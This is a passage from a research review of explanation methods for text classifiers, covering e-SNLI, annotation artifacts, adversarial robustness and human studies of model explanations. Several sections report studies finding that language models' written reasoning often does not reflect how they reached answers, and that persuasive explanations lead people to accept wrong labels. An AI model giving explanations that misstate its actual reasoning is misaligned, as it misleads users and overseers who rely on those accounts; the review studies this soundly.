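These scores are unstable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything from two other random starting points, the score of −15.8 on e-SNLI became −5.6 and −4.7, though the ranking of the designs mostly held. With RoBERTa in place of T5, the human explanations in e-SNLI scored −1.1, so they no longer seemed to help. The researchers also took the simulator's place for 600 examples. Their judgments of whether an explanation leaked correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their judgments of whether it helped correlated less well (0.29).

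LAS also doesn't measure whether a label depends on its explanation. The design that predicts a label and then explains it matched the human score on e-SNLI, even though its explanation can't affect the label. The design with two networks and a single explanation does give the explanation to the classifier, and it scored 0.6. A high LAS shows that an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output without naming it, but doesn't show how the model reached that output.

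The adjustment for leakage also doesn't separate form from content. "Leaning over a truck implies touching it" reveals entailment through both the word "implies" and the reason itself, and the simulator treats an explanation as leaking in either case. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. *RORA* (2024) tries to isolate the undesirable kind of leakage. It identifies the words in an explanation that may reveal the label, creates additional training examples with those words edited, and trains the observer to ignore them, so explanations that merely restate the label no longer get inflated scores.

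People are poor judges of the difference. In the study by Hase and colleagues, crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the label. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. In tests of three language models on e-SNLI, *ICE* (2026) similarly found that highlighted words' agreement with human highlights had practically no correlation with their faithfulness.

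Explanations can also mislead people trying to predict a model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a language model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanation helped most when it stated a criterion they could apply directly. In other cases it was a persuasive story, and some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

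### Interventions on newer models

A language model that reasons before answering can rely on the text or on its own reasoning, whichever is easier to use. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows this in an artificial setting. The researchers trained a small transformer on chains of three expressions that served as the prompt, the reasoning step and the answer. The model based its answer on the reasoning step, which was simpler than the prompt. When they trained another model with the first two expressions swapped, it based its answer on the prompt, now the simpler of the two, and skipped the reasoning step.

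This result is consistent with how NILE behaved without negative examples. The form of an explanation is a simpler cue than its content, and the processor relied on form until training with negative examples stopped that from working. The result also suggests that placing the explanation before the label is not enough to make a model use the explanation, though natural language is much messier than these chains.

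Tests on full-sized models point to the same conclusion. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) made damaging edits that added a new word to medical material, then recorded whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the word and whether its answer changed. If both happened, the reasoning may have produced the change. If the reasoning mentioned the word but the answer stayed the same, the model may have considered the edit and found another route to its answer. The worrying cases are those where the edit should matter, but the reasoning doesn't mention the new word and the answer doesn't change. This happened about half the time even with a model trained for explicit reasoning.

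When the software detected a mention of the edit in the reasoning, human checkers agreed only 49% of the time. But it rarely missed a real mention, so its errors mostly made the reasoning look more responsive than it was. The main result also barely changed when a language model replaced the software.

How much the label depends on the written explanation probably varies with the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) attributes part of this variation to difficulty. If so, the label is unlikely to depend much on the explanation in e-SNLI, where the sentence pairs are short and relatively easy.

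In the study of difficulty, the researchers altered one reasoning step at a time, a limitation shared by many tests of this kind. A model may ignore a single step that conflicts with all the others, but it might still have followed an argument whose steps were altered consistently. The main models were also small, with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

Accuracy dropped when Dhaini and colleagues shuffled the explanations attached to the solved examples in the prompt. Those explanations were not about the pair that the model had to label, so the drop doesn't show that the label depends on what the model's explanation of that pair says. In part of the study, the models had written the explanations to justify correct answers to questions they had originally got wrong. Such an explanation can improve a later answer without describing how the model reached any earlier one.

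*What Would Falsify It?* warns that a cue may have influenced an explanation even if changing the cue's internal representation leaves the explanation the same. The information could be spread over several positions in the text, or stored in a way that the intervention doesn't reach. Editing the explanation's text avoids this problem, because the researcher knows exactly what the next network received.

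Researchers can also train a classifier to depend on the explanation, as NILE does with negative examples. *CAuSE* (2025) explains classifiers that combine images and text, including one for the picture version of e-SNLI. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a text generator to explain it, along with a second classifier that reads only the explanation. The second classifier learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, including when the researchers alter the first one's internal state.

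In the paper's example, an alteration lowers the first classifier's probability for one label from 0.82 to 0.24 and the second classifier's from 0.65 to 0.33. The explanation must therefore carry information about the first classifier's internal state, which it would not need just to imitate human sentences. But the second classifier's probability could fall with the first's because it recognises whether the explanation has the form used for entailment, neutral or contradiction. Rewriting the explanation to give a different reason in the same form would test this.

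## How artificial are the explanations and the data behind them?

The label network in the 2018 e-SNLI pipeline could do well by recognising the form of an explanation. It learned those forms from its training data, so its results depend on how people made that data. Both the generated explanations and the data are artificial. A network composed the explanations to resemble reasons a person would give. People wrote the sentences and reasons in the data as research material, and no real decision depended on them.

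### Sentences written to order

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, whose premises are captions that crowd workers had already written for a large set of photographs in other projects. New workers then received a caption and wrote three hypotheses to fit labels they were given in advance: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

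For the truck pair, one person described a photograph of a man in an orange vest. Another was asked for a true sentence and wrote "A man is touching a truck", and a third explained why it was true. None of them needed to know whether the man was touching the truck. A fact-checker instead starts with a claim that somebody made for their own reasons and has to work out its label.

SNLI's sentences are artificial, but its labels seem mostly reliable. *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) reports that at least three out of five raters agreed on the label for 98% of the pairs selected for checking. Up to two raters could still disagree on a pair, but the result suggests that few labels are simply wrong. The problem is how the workers worded the hypotheses.

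### Getting the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labeled 67.0% of the test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

The workers developed habits that saved effort. To write a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For a false sentence, they wrote that nobody was there or that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs.

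To find these words, the researchers calculated

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

which is zero when a word occurs with a label exactly as often as chance would predict, and rises as the two occur together more often. Individually, the words with the highest scores are rare. None of the top five for contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of contradictions. A classifier reaches 67% by combining a great many small clues, so deleting a few words from the dataset wouldn't fix the problem.

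The length of the hypothesis is another clue to the label. About half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments, and about half of those with at least 12 are neutral. The invented classifier that returned entailment for any hypothesis under seven words would therefore do better than chance on hypotheses of five words or fewer.

Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. Workers saw an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the true hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and the possible hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" both became signs of entailment, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutrality.

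Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had got wrong. The best of three stronger networks scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. Their conclusion seems right, but 72.7% is more than twice what guessing would achieve, so the network must have learned something about how the two sentences relate.

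The researchers found no simple way to clean the data. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Many of the clues also reflect valid inferences. A dog is an animal, and a network trained without sentence pairs that rely on such facts would be worse at inference.

More varied premises help somewhat. Williams, Nangia and Bowman say on the website for MultiNLI, a similar dataset of 433,000 pairs, that it covers many kinds of speech and writing. *Lost in Inference* (2024) counts nine sources for its premises. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label, because workers had again written the hypotheses to fit assigned labels. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a check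 of ten NLI datasets, in which hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six.

### Sixty-six labels and seven explanations

Camburu and colleagues trained hypothesis-only networks, which got 66 of 100 labels right but scored only 6.83 for explanations. The team therefore described explanations as roughly ten times harder to produce from spurious clues than labels.

The tenfold figure exaggerates the difference, since random guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost no explanations. A fairer comparison is how far each score falls when the premise is hidden, and it still shows that explanations depend on the premise much more than labels do. With both sentences, predict-and-explain labelled 80 of the same 100 pairs correctly, and the plain explain-then-predict model scored 49.8% for its explanations. Hiding the premise therefore reduced correct labels by about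 a sixth and correct explanations by about six-sevenths.

Much of this follows from what an explanation is. For example, a network could not write that leaning over a truck implies touching it without the information that the man was leaning over a truck.

A classifier in normal use also has the premise. It could choose the label "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "nobody", then use the premise to write a suitable reason, and the graders would give that reason full marks. The experiment shows that clues in the hypothesis are not enough to write a good explanation, but a classifier that writes good explanations may still be using those clues to choose its labels.

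### Leaving the captions behind

A model that has learned to reason about sentences in general should also give good explanations for sentences from other datasets. Camburu and colleagues tested predict-and-explain, without further training, on MultiNLI and on SICK, the set of fairly simple pairs that LangPro was tested on.

| | SNLI | SICK | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy without explanations (%) | 84.01 | 53.27 | 57.00 |
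| Label accuracy with explanations (%) | 83.96 | 53.54 | 57.16 |
| Correct explanations among correct labels (%) | 34.68 | 30.64 | 1.92 |

Training on explanations made almost no difference to label accuracy on the new datasets. The explanations transferred fairly well to SICK, whose sentences also describe everyday scenes and come partly from photo captions. On MultiNLI they were mostly nonsense or off topic. The 1.92% figure would match one correct explanation among 52 correctly labelled pairs.

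One MultiNLI premise, from a work of fiction, reads "The Old One always comforted Ca'daan, except today." The hypothesis is that Ca'daan knew the Old One very well. Training on captions does little to prepare a generator to explain this pair. The generator's failure on MultiNLI did not show in the label accuracy, which was slightly higher there than on SICK.

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar ran a similar test with pretrained networks. They trained the networks on SNLI, measured label accuracy on MultiNLI, and had three annotators grade the explanations for the first 100 pairs in MultiNLI's development set.

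| Model | SNLI labels correct (%) | MultiNLI labels correct (%) | Correct explanations per 100 MultiNLI pairs | Correct explanations among correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 pipeline, rebuilt | 86.2 | 56.1 | 22.7 | 47.2 |
| NILE, processor reads explanations only (Append) | 88.1 | 61.3 | 43.3 | 74.7 |
| NILE, Independent, no negative examples | 90.9 | 74.8 | 49.7 | 73.0 |
| NILE, Independent, negative examples | 90.7 | 72.9 | 45.7 | 71.4 |
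| Label first, matching explanation afterwards | 91.5 | 79.3 | 47.7 | 69.1 |

Pretraining clearly improved the explanations, which had almost completely failed in 2018. But making the label depend on an explanation reduced accuracy, especially on MultiNLI. The label-first baseline beat NILE with negative examples by 0.8 points on SNLI and by 6.4 on MultiNLI. The two models whose final network receives only explanations scored about 27 and 30 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI. When the generator produces a poor explanation for unfamiliar text, a classifier that also receives the text can still predict the correct label.

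Kumar and Talukdar present these results as evidence that NILE's explanations generalise better. NILE did produce about twice as many correct explanations as the rebuilt pipeline, but the label-first baseline, which uses the same generators, did just as well as NILE, within the error expected from 100 pairs. The improvement therefore seems to come from having a separate generator for each label, not from making the label depend on the explanation.

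### A test on 19 datasets

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on a much larger scale. They trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, a newer language model with 7 billion parameters, to generate a label followed by an explanation. They then ran them on 19 other datasets for inference, fact-checking and finding false statements in machine-written summaries.

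They chose these two models partly because the texts used to pretrain them are public. Most developers of large language models don't disclose their training data, so an outsider can't tell whether it included a supposedly unfamiliar dataset. A transfer test of a leading commercial model today would have the same problem.

The models still predicted labels poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. After training on 128 e-SNLI examples per label, OLMo had a macro-F1 of 0.86 on e-SNLI's test set but 0.54 on the other three-label datasets. T5, trained on all of e-SNLI, scored only 0.58 on HANS, a two-label set of template sentences designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts.

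Crowd workers rated explanations for correctly labelled items from three of the datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. T5 averaged 0.678 after training on all of e-SNLI and 0.679 after training on 64 carefully selected examples per label. OLMo averaged 0.643 with 128 examples per label but 0.408 with the full dataset, the worst result of any model the workers rated. Yang and colleagues suspect that so much training on e-SNLI made OLMo lose more general skills. The ratings suggest that a pretrained model can learn most of what e-SNLI offers about writing explanations from a few hundred examples. They can't be compared with the percentages from 2018 and 2020, because the graders used different scales.

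Explanations were also worse for longer texts. On an automatic measure of quality that also runs from 0 to 1, T5 trained on all of e-SNLI averaged 0.44 on the inference datasets, 0.29 on fact-checking and 0.20 on summaries, where the source documents are hundreds of words long. The measure is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the workers' ratings was 0.48, but those ratings were also lowest for summaries.

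### Are the human reasons good arguments?

Models learn to explain from human explanations, and researchers often grade the models' output against the same explanations. But the e-SNLI workers wrote theirs to justify labels they had been given, and many of the explanations in one version of CoS-E are useless.

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, applied a stricter standard. They translated a sample of e-SNLI entailment pairs and their explanations into formal logic, then checked whether each hypothesis followed from its premise and explanation. They did the same for two sets of science questions, WorldTree and QASC, with the correct answer as the conclusion.

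| Verdict on the human explanation (%) | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every part is needed | 31.4 | 12.2 | 17.6 |
| Valid, but some parts are not needed | 31.4 | 26.5 | 7.8 |
| Invalid, but a plausible assumption would repair it | 17.6 | 38.8 | 21.6 |
| Logical error | 9.8 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| No discernible argument | 9.8 | 16.3 | 35.3 |

The explanation "A violin is an instrument" gets the best verdict because it supplies exactly what a reader needs to conclude that a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. In another pair, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, and the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head. The explanation, "People are bandaging an injured head wound", is valid but only repeats what the reader has already read.

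One QASC question asks which group of animals chordates belong to, and its official answer is vertebrates. The explanation is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system. Sharing a feature doesn't make one group part of the other, and the answer is also backwards, since vertebrates are a kind of chordate.

Valentino and colleagues emphasise that most of the explanations across the three datasets are invalid. But in e-SNLI, only 37% are invalid, and nearly half of those lack only a plausible assumption. People normally leave out what they expect a listener to know, so validity is a strict standard for an ordinary sentence. These omissions matter more in an explain-then-predict model, where the second network has to supply whatever the explanation leaves out.

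Logical errors and missing arguments make up 19.6% of the e-SNLI sample, close to the 19.55% error rate that Camburu and colleagues found for entailment pairs when they graded explanations by hand. The match is partly coincidence, since Camburu and colleagues also marked down explanations that only repeated the sentences. The sample behind the 19.6% figure is also small. The paper reporting it describes 100 explanations per dataset, but the e-SNLI percentages correspond to 51. Two annotators agreed on only 75% of the e-SNLI items they both checked.

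A valid argument can also rest on a false assumption. The explanation "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" would presumably pass, because the hypothesis follows if we accept the implication, which isn't strictly true.

### When language models write the data

Having people write explanations is expensive, and Braun and Kunz (2024), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, expect language models to take over more of this work. They gave GPT-3.5 a short instruction and six solved e-SNLI examples, two for each label, with the label before the explanation. The model also gave the label first for new pairs, so its explanations couldn't have affected its labels.

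Braun and Kunz wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 used a method simple enough to write down. They built a small model that compares parts of the two sentences, such as their subjects, verbs and locations, then applies fixed rules. If any two parts contradict, the label is contradiction. If every part of the hypothesis follows from something in the premise, the label is entailment. Otherwise, the label is neutral. Templates turn the comparisons into sentences.

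Although neither of the two versions closely resembled GPT-3.5, the contrast is still useful. A template sentence is stiff and obviously artificial, but it describes a comparison that helped determine the label. GPT-3.5's sentences sound much more human, but nobody knows what they describe about how the label was chosen.

Yang and colleagues trained on two datasets, e-SNLI and e-FEVER. GPT-3 wrote the explanations in e-FEVER, which are for claims checked against Wikipedia. The researchers removed incorrect explanations with a few simple rules. For some training sets from either dataset, they also used a network trained on people's judgments of explanations for SNLI pairs to score each explanation from 0 to 1, and discarded any that scored below 0.3.

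This network scored the human explanations in e-SNLI much higher than GPT-3's explanations in e-FEVER, with averages of 0.67 and 0.39. The comparison is a poor test of who writes better explanations, because the network learned to score from SNLI data and e-FEVER's texts are about three times as long as SNLI's. In the WT5 study, raters accepted a model's explanations for e-SNLI pairs more often than the human ones.

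Training on GPT-3's explanations in e-FEVER didn't make OLMo's own explanations noticeably worse. With 128 filtered examples per label, people rated them 0.639 after training on e-FEVER and 0.643 after training on e-SNLI. OLMo also labeled the 19 datasets better after e-FEVER, with an average macro-F1 of 0.63 compared with 0.56 after e-SNLI. But the two datasets also differ in their claims, labels and length, so we can't attribute the improvement to GPT-3's explanations.

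Filtering had mixed results. With 64 e-SNLI examples per label, it raised the human ratings for T5 from 0.621 to 0.679. But with 128 e-FEVER examples, T5's filtered examples scored slightly lower than randomly chosen ones (0.611 vs. 0.623). A filter trained on human approval selects for plausibility, and the next model learns from the examples that pass the filter.

Language models can also write the sentence pairs, but their text contains recurring patterns, as the crowd workers' did. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examined three NLI datasets whose hypotheses came from language models. Unlike in SNLI, a hypothesis beginning with "There" was usually an entailment, and the paper suggests that the models copied the word from examples in their prompts. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one of these datasets also did much better on the other machine-written ones than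 on SNLI. Different language models therefore seem to leave similar clues, so mixing their output may not dilute the clues as much as developers hope.

Machine-generated scores for named factors carry a related risk. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues built a hate-speech classifier whose adjective ratings come entirely from a language model, and these ratings can still be wrong even though they are repeatable. The researchers describe one earlier text bottleneck that combined human-annotated factors with others generated by ChatGPT, but others have used no human annotation.

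Suppose the language model tends to rate posts in a particular dialect as more "aggressive" than people would. The bottleneck would show a high score for "aggressive", and the final step would turn that score into a hate speech label. A moderator would see a readable reason and a calculation with no mistakes. To discover the pattern, someone would have to rate a sample of posts by hand and compare those ratings with the model's.

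## Do built-in explanations make classifiers sturdier or people's decisions better?

A classifier that has learned to link "nobody" with contradiction will fail on texts where the link doesn't hold. Supporters of built-in explanations hope that a model that has to produce explanations will rely less on such shortcuts, and that people who read the explanations will make better decisions than people who see only a label.

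Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, argue that built-in explanations should make classifiers sturdier, because explaining a label is harder than choosing it, so a model that explains well should also classify well. They define an explanation's usefulness as what it adds to the prediction when someone has to make a decision. An explanation of why a post is misleading could be plausible and faithful but still useless if the reader shares the post anyway.

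### Distracting sentences

A classifier that reads only a selected passage should cope well with irrelevant text, because the selector can leave it out. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests this by adding a sentence to the start or end of each text without changing the correct label. It compares an ordinary BERT classifier with two models that select words or sentences before classifying.

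Adding random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered the models' scores by only one or two percentage points. The team then added sentences that resembled real evidence. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review, and "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage supporting the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married. The table shows the results for the ordinary classifier and one of the selecting models. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies, all in percent.

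| Dataset | Full text, normal | Full text, distracted | Selected passage, normal | Selected passage, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, fact-checking | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| SQuAD, question answering | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 |
| Beer reviews, appearance | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews, cleanliness | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 |

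Chen and colleagues judge robustness by how much accuracy drops when a distraction is added. By that measure, selecting a passage helped on four of the five datasets. But the model that selects a passage was often less accurate before the distraction was added. With the distraction, it was clearly more accurate than the model without selection only on FEVER and the beer reviews, about equal on MultiRC, and worse on the other two datasets.

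The hotel reviews show how selection can backfire. When the added sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the selector picked out the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. It had learned to find words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. If it passes "dirty" to the classifier without "car", the classifier lacks the context it would need to correct the mistake, which a classifier given the full text would have.

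Training the selector on human highlights didn't make the classifier more robust to the distraction. On FEVER, it raised normal accuracy from 87.8% to 90.2%, but accuracy with the distraction was 81.4%, slightly lower than when the selector was trained without highlights. On MultiRC, the selector trained on highlights chose the added sentence 58.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the one trained without them. Learning to find what people highlight may also make a selector more likely to choose text that imitates it.

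An easier remedy worked better: inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and training the selector to leave them out. The distraction then lowered accuracy on FEVER only from 87.6% to 87.0%. A full-text classifier that received the same training and also learned to mark the evidence still fell from 91.8% to 78.7%. That classifier could use a sentence even after marking it as irrelevant. This is good evidence that the bottleneck itself can protect a classifier, provided the selector has learned what to exclude.

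### Learning to explain a label already chosen

A self-rationalising model that outputs the label first lacks this protection. Explanations could make it more robust only by changing what it learns about labels during training.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether built-in explanations make classifiers sturdier in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained over 700 models, using versions of T5, BART and GPT-2 with 140 to 774 million parameters. For NLI, each model learned from between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs, with or without e-SNLI explanations. They also built a test set of pairs in which a word that usually signals one label, such as "sleeping" for contradiction, appears with a different label.

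The next table gives results for the larger BART model after training on 1,000 pairs. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the explanations, so each pair came with one written for another pair.

| Test set | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SNLI pairs | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Pairs that people edited to change the label | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
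| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| Pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Pairs with misleading words | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |

The explanations helped a little on every test, and the shuffled ones made results worse on every test except HANS, where all three versions were close to guessing. So the gains depended on the content of the explanations and not just on extra writing practice.

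With more training data, explanations often went from helping to hurting. On the bigger datasets, every model except the larger BART did worse on some of the hard tests when trained with explanations than when trained on labels alone. T5 did worse on HANS at every training size. Explanations may help a network learn which words matter when it has few examples, but with 100,000 examples the labels may already teach it that, and learning to write explanations may only reduce its accuracy.

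The effect also depended on the type of explanation. On commonsense questions, 1,000 explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and accuracy still fell when they were shortened to the length of the first kind.

### Swapping words

Camburu and her co-authors had hoped that generating an explanation before the label would lead to labels chosen for better reasons. In *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes the labels harder to change with an attack. They rebuilt the 2018 pipeline with pretrained networks and attacked it with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two programs that try to change the label by replacing words with close substitutes. A pair counts as correct after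 an attack only if its original label was correct and the program failed to change it.

| Accuracy on e-SNLI (%) | BERT, no explanation | Explain first, BERT encoder | Explain first, RoBERTa encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.13 | 86.72 | 87.97 |
| TextFooler on the premise | 24.93 | 27.76 | 28.74 |
| TextFooler on the hypothesis | 10.33 | 13.86 | 16.31 |
| BERT-Attack on the premise | 19.26 | 25.18 | 25.40 |
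| BERT-Attack on the hypothesis | 9.16 | 15.23 | 16.11 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because RoBERTa is a stronger network than BERT, with or without explanations. It shows a gain of about three to six points under attack and a loss of 3.4 points on normal text. Both kinds of model still failed on most attacked pairs. Two versions with weaker explanation generators were less accurate than plain BERT under some of the attacks on the premise.

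The gain also doesn't show that the pipeline used better reasons. An attack can change the label only by changing the explanation. If the label network responds mainly to the explanation's form, many word swaps will leave the template "Just because … doesn't mean …" intact, so the label will stay the same. A model can be stable under small edits because it ignores details, which is dangerous in NLI, where a single word can reverse the right answer.

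### Why the results conflict

Josh Magnus Ludan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Explanation-based finetuning makes models more robust to spurious cues*. This need not contradict Ross and colleagues, who found that explanations could help or hurt robustness, depending on the model and the amount of data. Within the BART and GPT-2 families, larger models generally gained more from explanations. SNLI also contains 3,496 features that occur with a particular label more often than chance would predict, compared with 43 in the commonsense dataset, so explanations have much more to correct there.

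Robustness also covers several properties. One team added sentences, another replaced words, and the third looked for cases where a familiar clue suggests the wrong label. Even within the last experiment, the effect of explanations on the edited pairs correlated at only 0.27 with their effect on HANS. A developer who expects one kind of change in the input can learn little from a test of another kind.

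All the fine-tuned models tested above are small by 2026 standards. Work on larger language models has mostly moved to putting explanations in the prompt. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023) and *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) both report that this improves robustness. But this is a different use of explanations, so these results don't show whether a bottleneck would make a current model sturdier.

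### How to test whether an explanation helps a person

In the standard experiment, one group of participants does a task alone, a second also sees a model's label, and a third sees the label with an explanation. Researchers also measure how well the model does by itself. The difference between the second and third groups shows what the explanation adds, while comparing the two groups that had help against the model alone shows whether involving a person was worthwhile at all.

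Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations made people more accurate, and found that the model alone would almost always have done better. In one of these studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time when shown a model's predictions and explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

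Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. Each of their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The team picked items so that the model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the model.

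Everyone who received help saw the model's label and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words, chosen by LIME or by an expert. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments prepared by an expert. None of these explanations came from a glass-box classifier, and the LSAT arguments did not reflect how the model reached its answer. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to reasons, whatever their source.

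On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's predicted label and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the model alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted label gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the label and confidence on any of the three tasks.

### Accepting a wrong label

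The averages hide a larger effect. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They had become more willing to agree with it in both cases. Researchers call this over-reliance. If p is the share of items that the model gets right, a is people's accuracy on those items and b is their accuracy on the rest, then

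team accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · b

With p = 0.84, a rise of 2 points in a cancels out a fall of 10.5 points in b. An explanation can therefore make people much worse at catching errors without changing the overall score. In moderation or fraud detection, catching errors may be the only reason to employ a person.

An explanation can do well by one standard for the same reason it does badly by another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, proposed a task in which people guess a text's class from the highlighted fragments alone. A method scores well if people guess the class that the model predicted, even when the model was wrong. This suits a developer looking for the model's weaknesses, but in those cases the same convincing fragments would mislead someone who had to decide what the text was about.

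Free-text reasons carry a similar risk. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people a question, showed them a reason written by GPT-3 or one of two T5 models, and asked the question again. They avoided NLI because people were already better at it than the models. The table uses the majority answer of five people.

| Answers before and after the reason | StrategyQA (%) | OBQA (%) |
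|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right ("useful") | 17.83 | 15.26 |
| Wrong at the end ("not useful") | 35.00 | 54.88 |
| Right both times ("unsure") | 47.16 | 29.85 |

The first row makes the reasons look less helpful than they were, because it includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to correct. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, at most 52.83% of the first answers were wrong, so at least a third of the wrong ones became right. On OBQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, at least about a fifth of the wrong answers became right. The middle row combines people whom the reason misled with people who were wrong all along. No group answered twice without seeing a reason, so some of the corrections may have come from a second look at the question.

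In one of the "useful" reasons, the Harlem Renaissance begins in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. That reason still led people to answer correctly whether Al Capone could have read works from the period. This success would be a bad reason for a user to trust the model.

Developers also can't find useful explanations by looking for accurate models. Joshi and colleagues found almost no association between whether a model answered a question correctly and whether its explanation helped people. When they trained a model to write explanations that helped another model answer related questions, useful explanations became only 2% more common and misleading ones only 4% less common.

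### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a glass-box design, in two experiments with 705 people in total. In the first, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The second used photographs of two species of sparrow.

Each model detected six named factors and combined them in a weighted sum. For emails, the factors included "time pressure", "reply request" and "problem alert". For birds, they were visible features such as a striped chest. Three factors pointed towards each label. The researchers trained the two steps separately, which limits concept leakage.

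Some participants worked alone. Others saw only the model's label, saw the label and the factors, or saw both and could switch factors on and off to see how the label changed. Each person judged ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them.

| Accuracy (%) | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 73 |
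| Model alone | 80 | 80 |
| Person with label | 81 | 79 |
| Person with label and fixed factors | 83 | 82 |
| Person with label and editable factors | 83 | 83 |

On emails, people did significantly better with any form of help than with none, but seeing the factors was not significantly better than seeing only the label. On birds, both groups that saw factors did significantly better than people working alone, while the group that saw only the label did not. However, the differences between the three groups with help were too small to be conclusive.

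The most encouraging result for text comes from emails that the model misclassified. People who saw only the model's label judged 55% of these emails correctly, while people who also saw the fixed factors judged 68% correctly, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). The published figures imply that both groups were right on roughly 87% of the emails that the model classified correctly. If so, the factors helped people reject wrong labels without making them reject more correct ones.

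The results for birds were less encouraging. The rounded figures imply that people working alone were right on about 70% of the birds that the model got wrong, compared with about 55% for people who saw the model's label and about 50% for those who also saw factors they couldn't edit. People who could edit the factors were right on 60%. None of these differences was significant, but they look more like over-reliance than protection from it.

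Participants changed the model's wrong factors more often than its right ones. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong factors and 5% of the right ones. The gap was smaller on emails, at 22% and 9%, perhaps because people can reasonably disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure. Accuracy was 88% on bird photographs where people changed a factor and 79% on the others. For emails, editing made no difference to accuracy.

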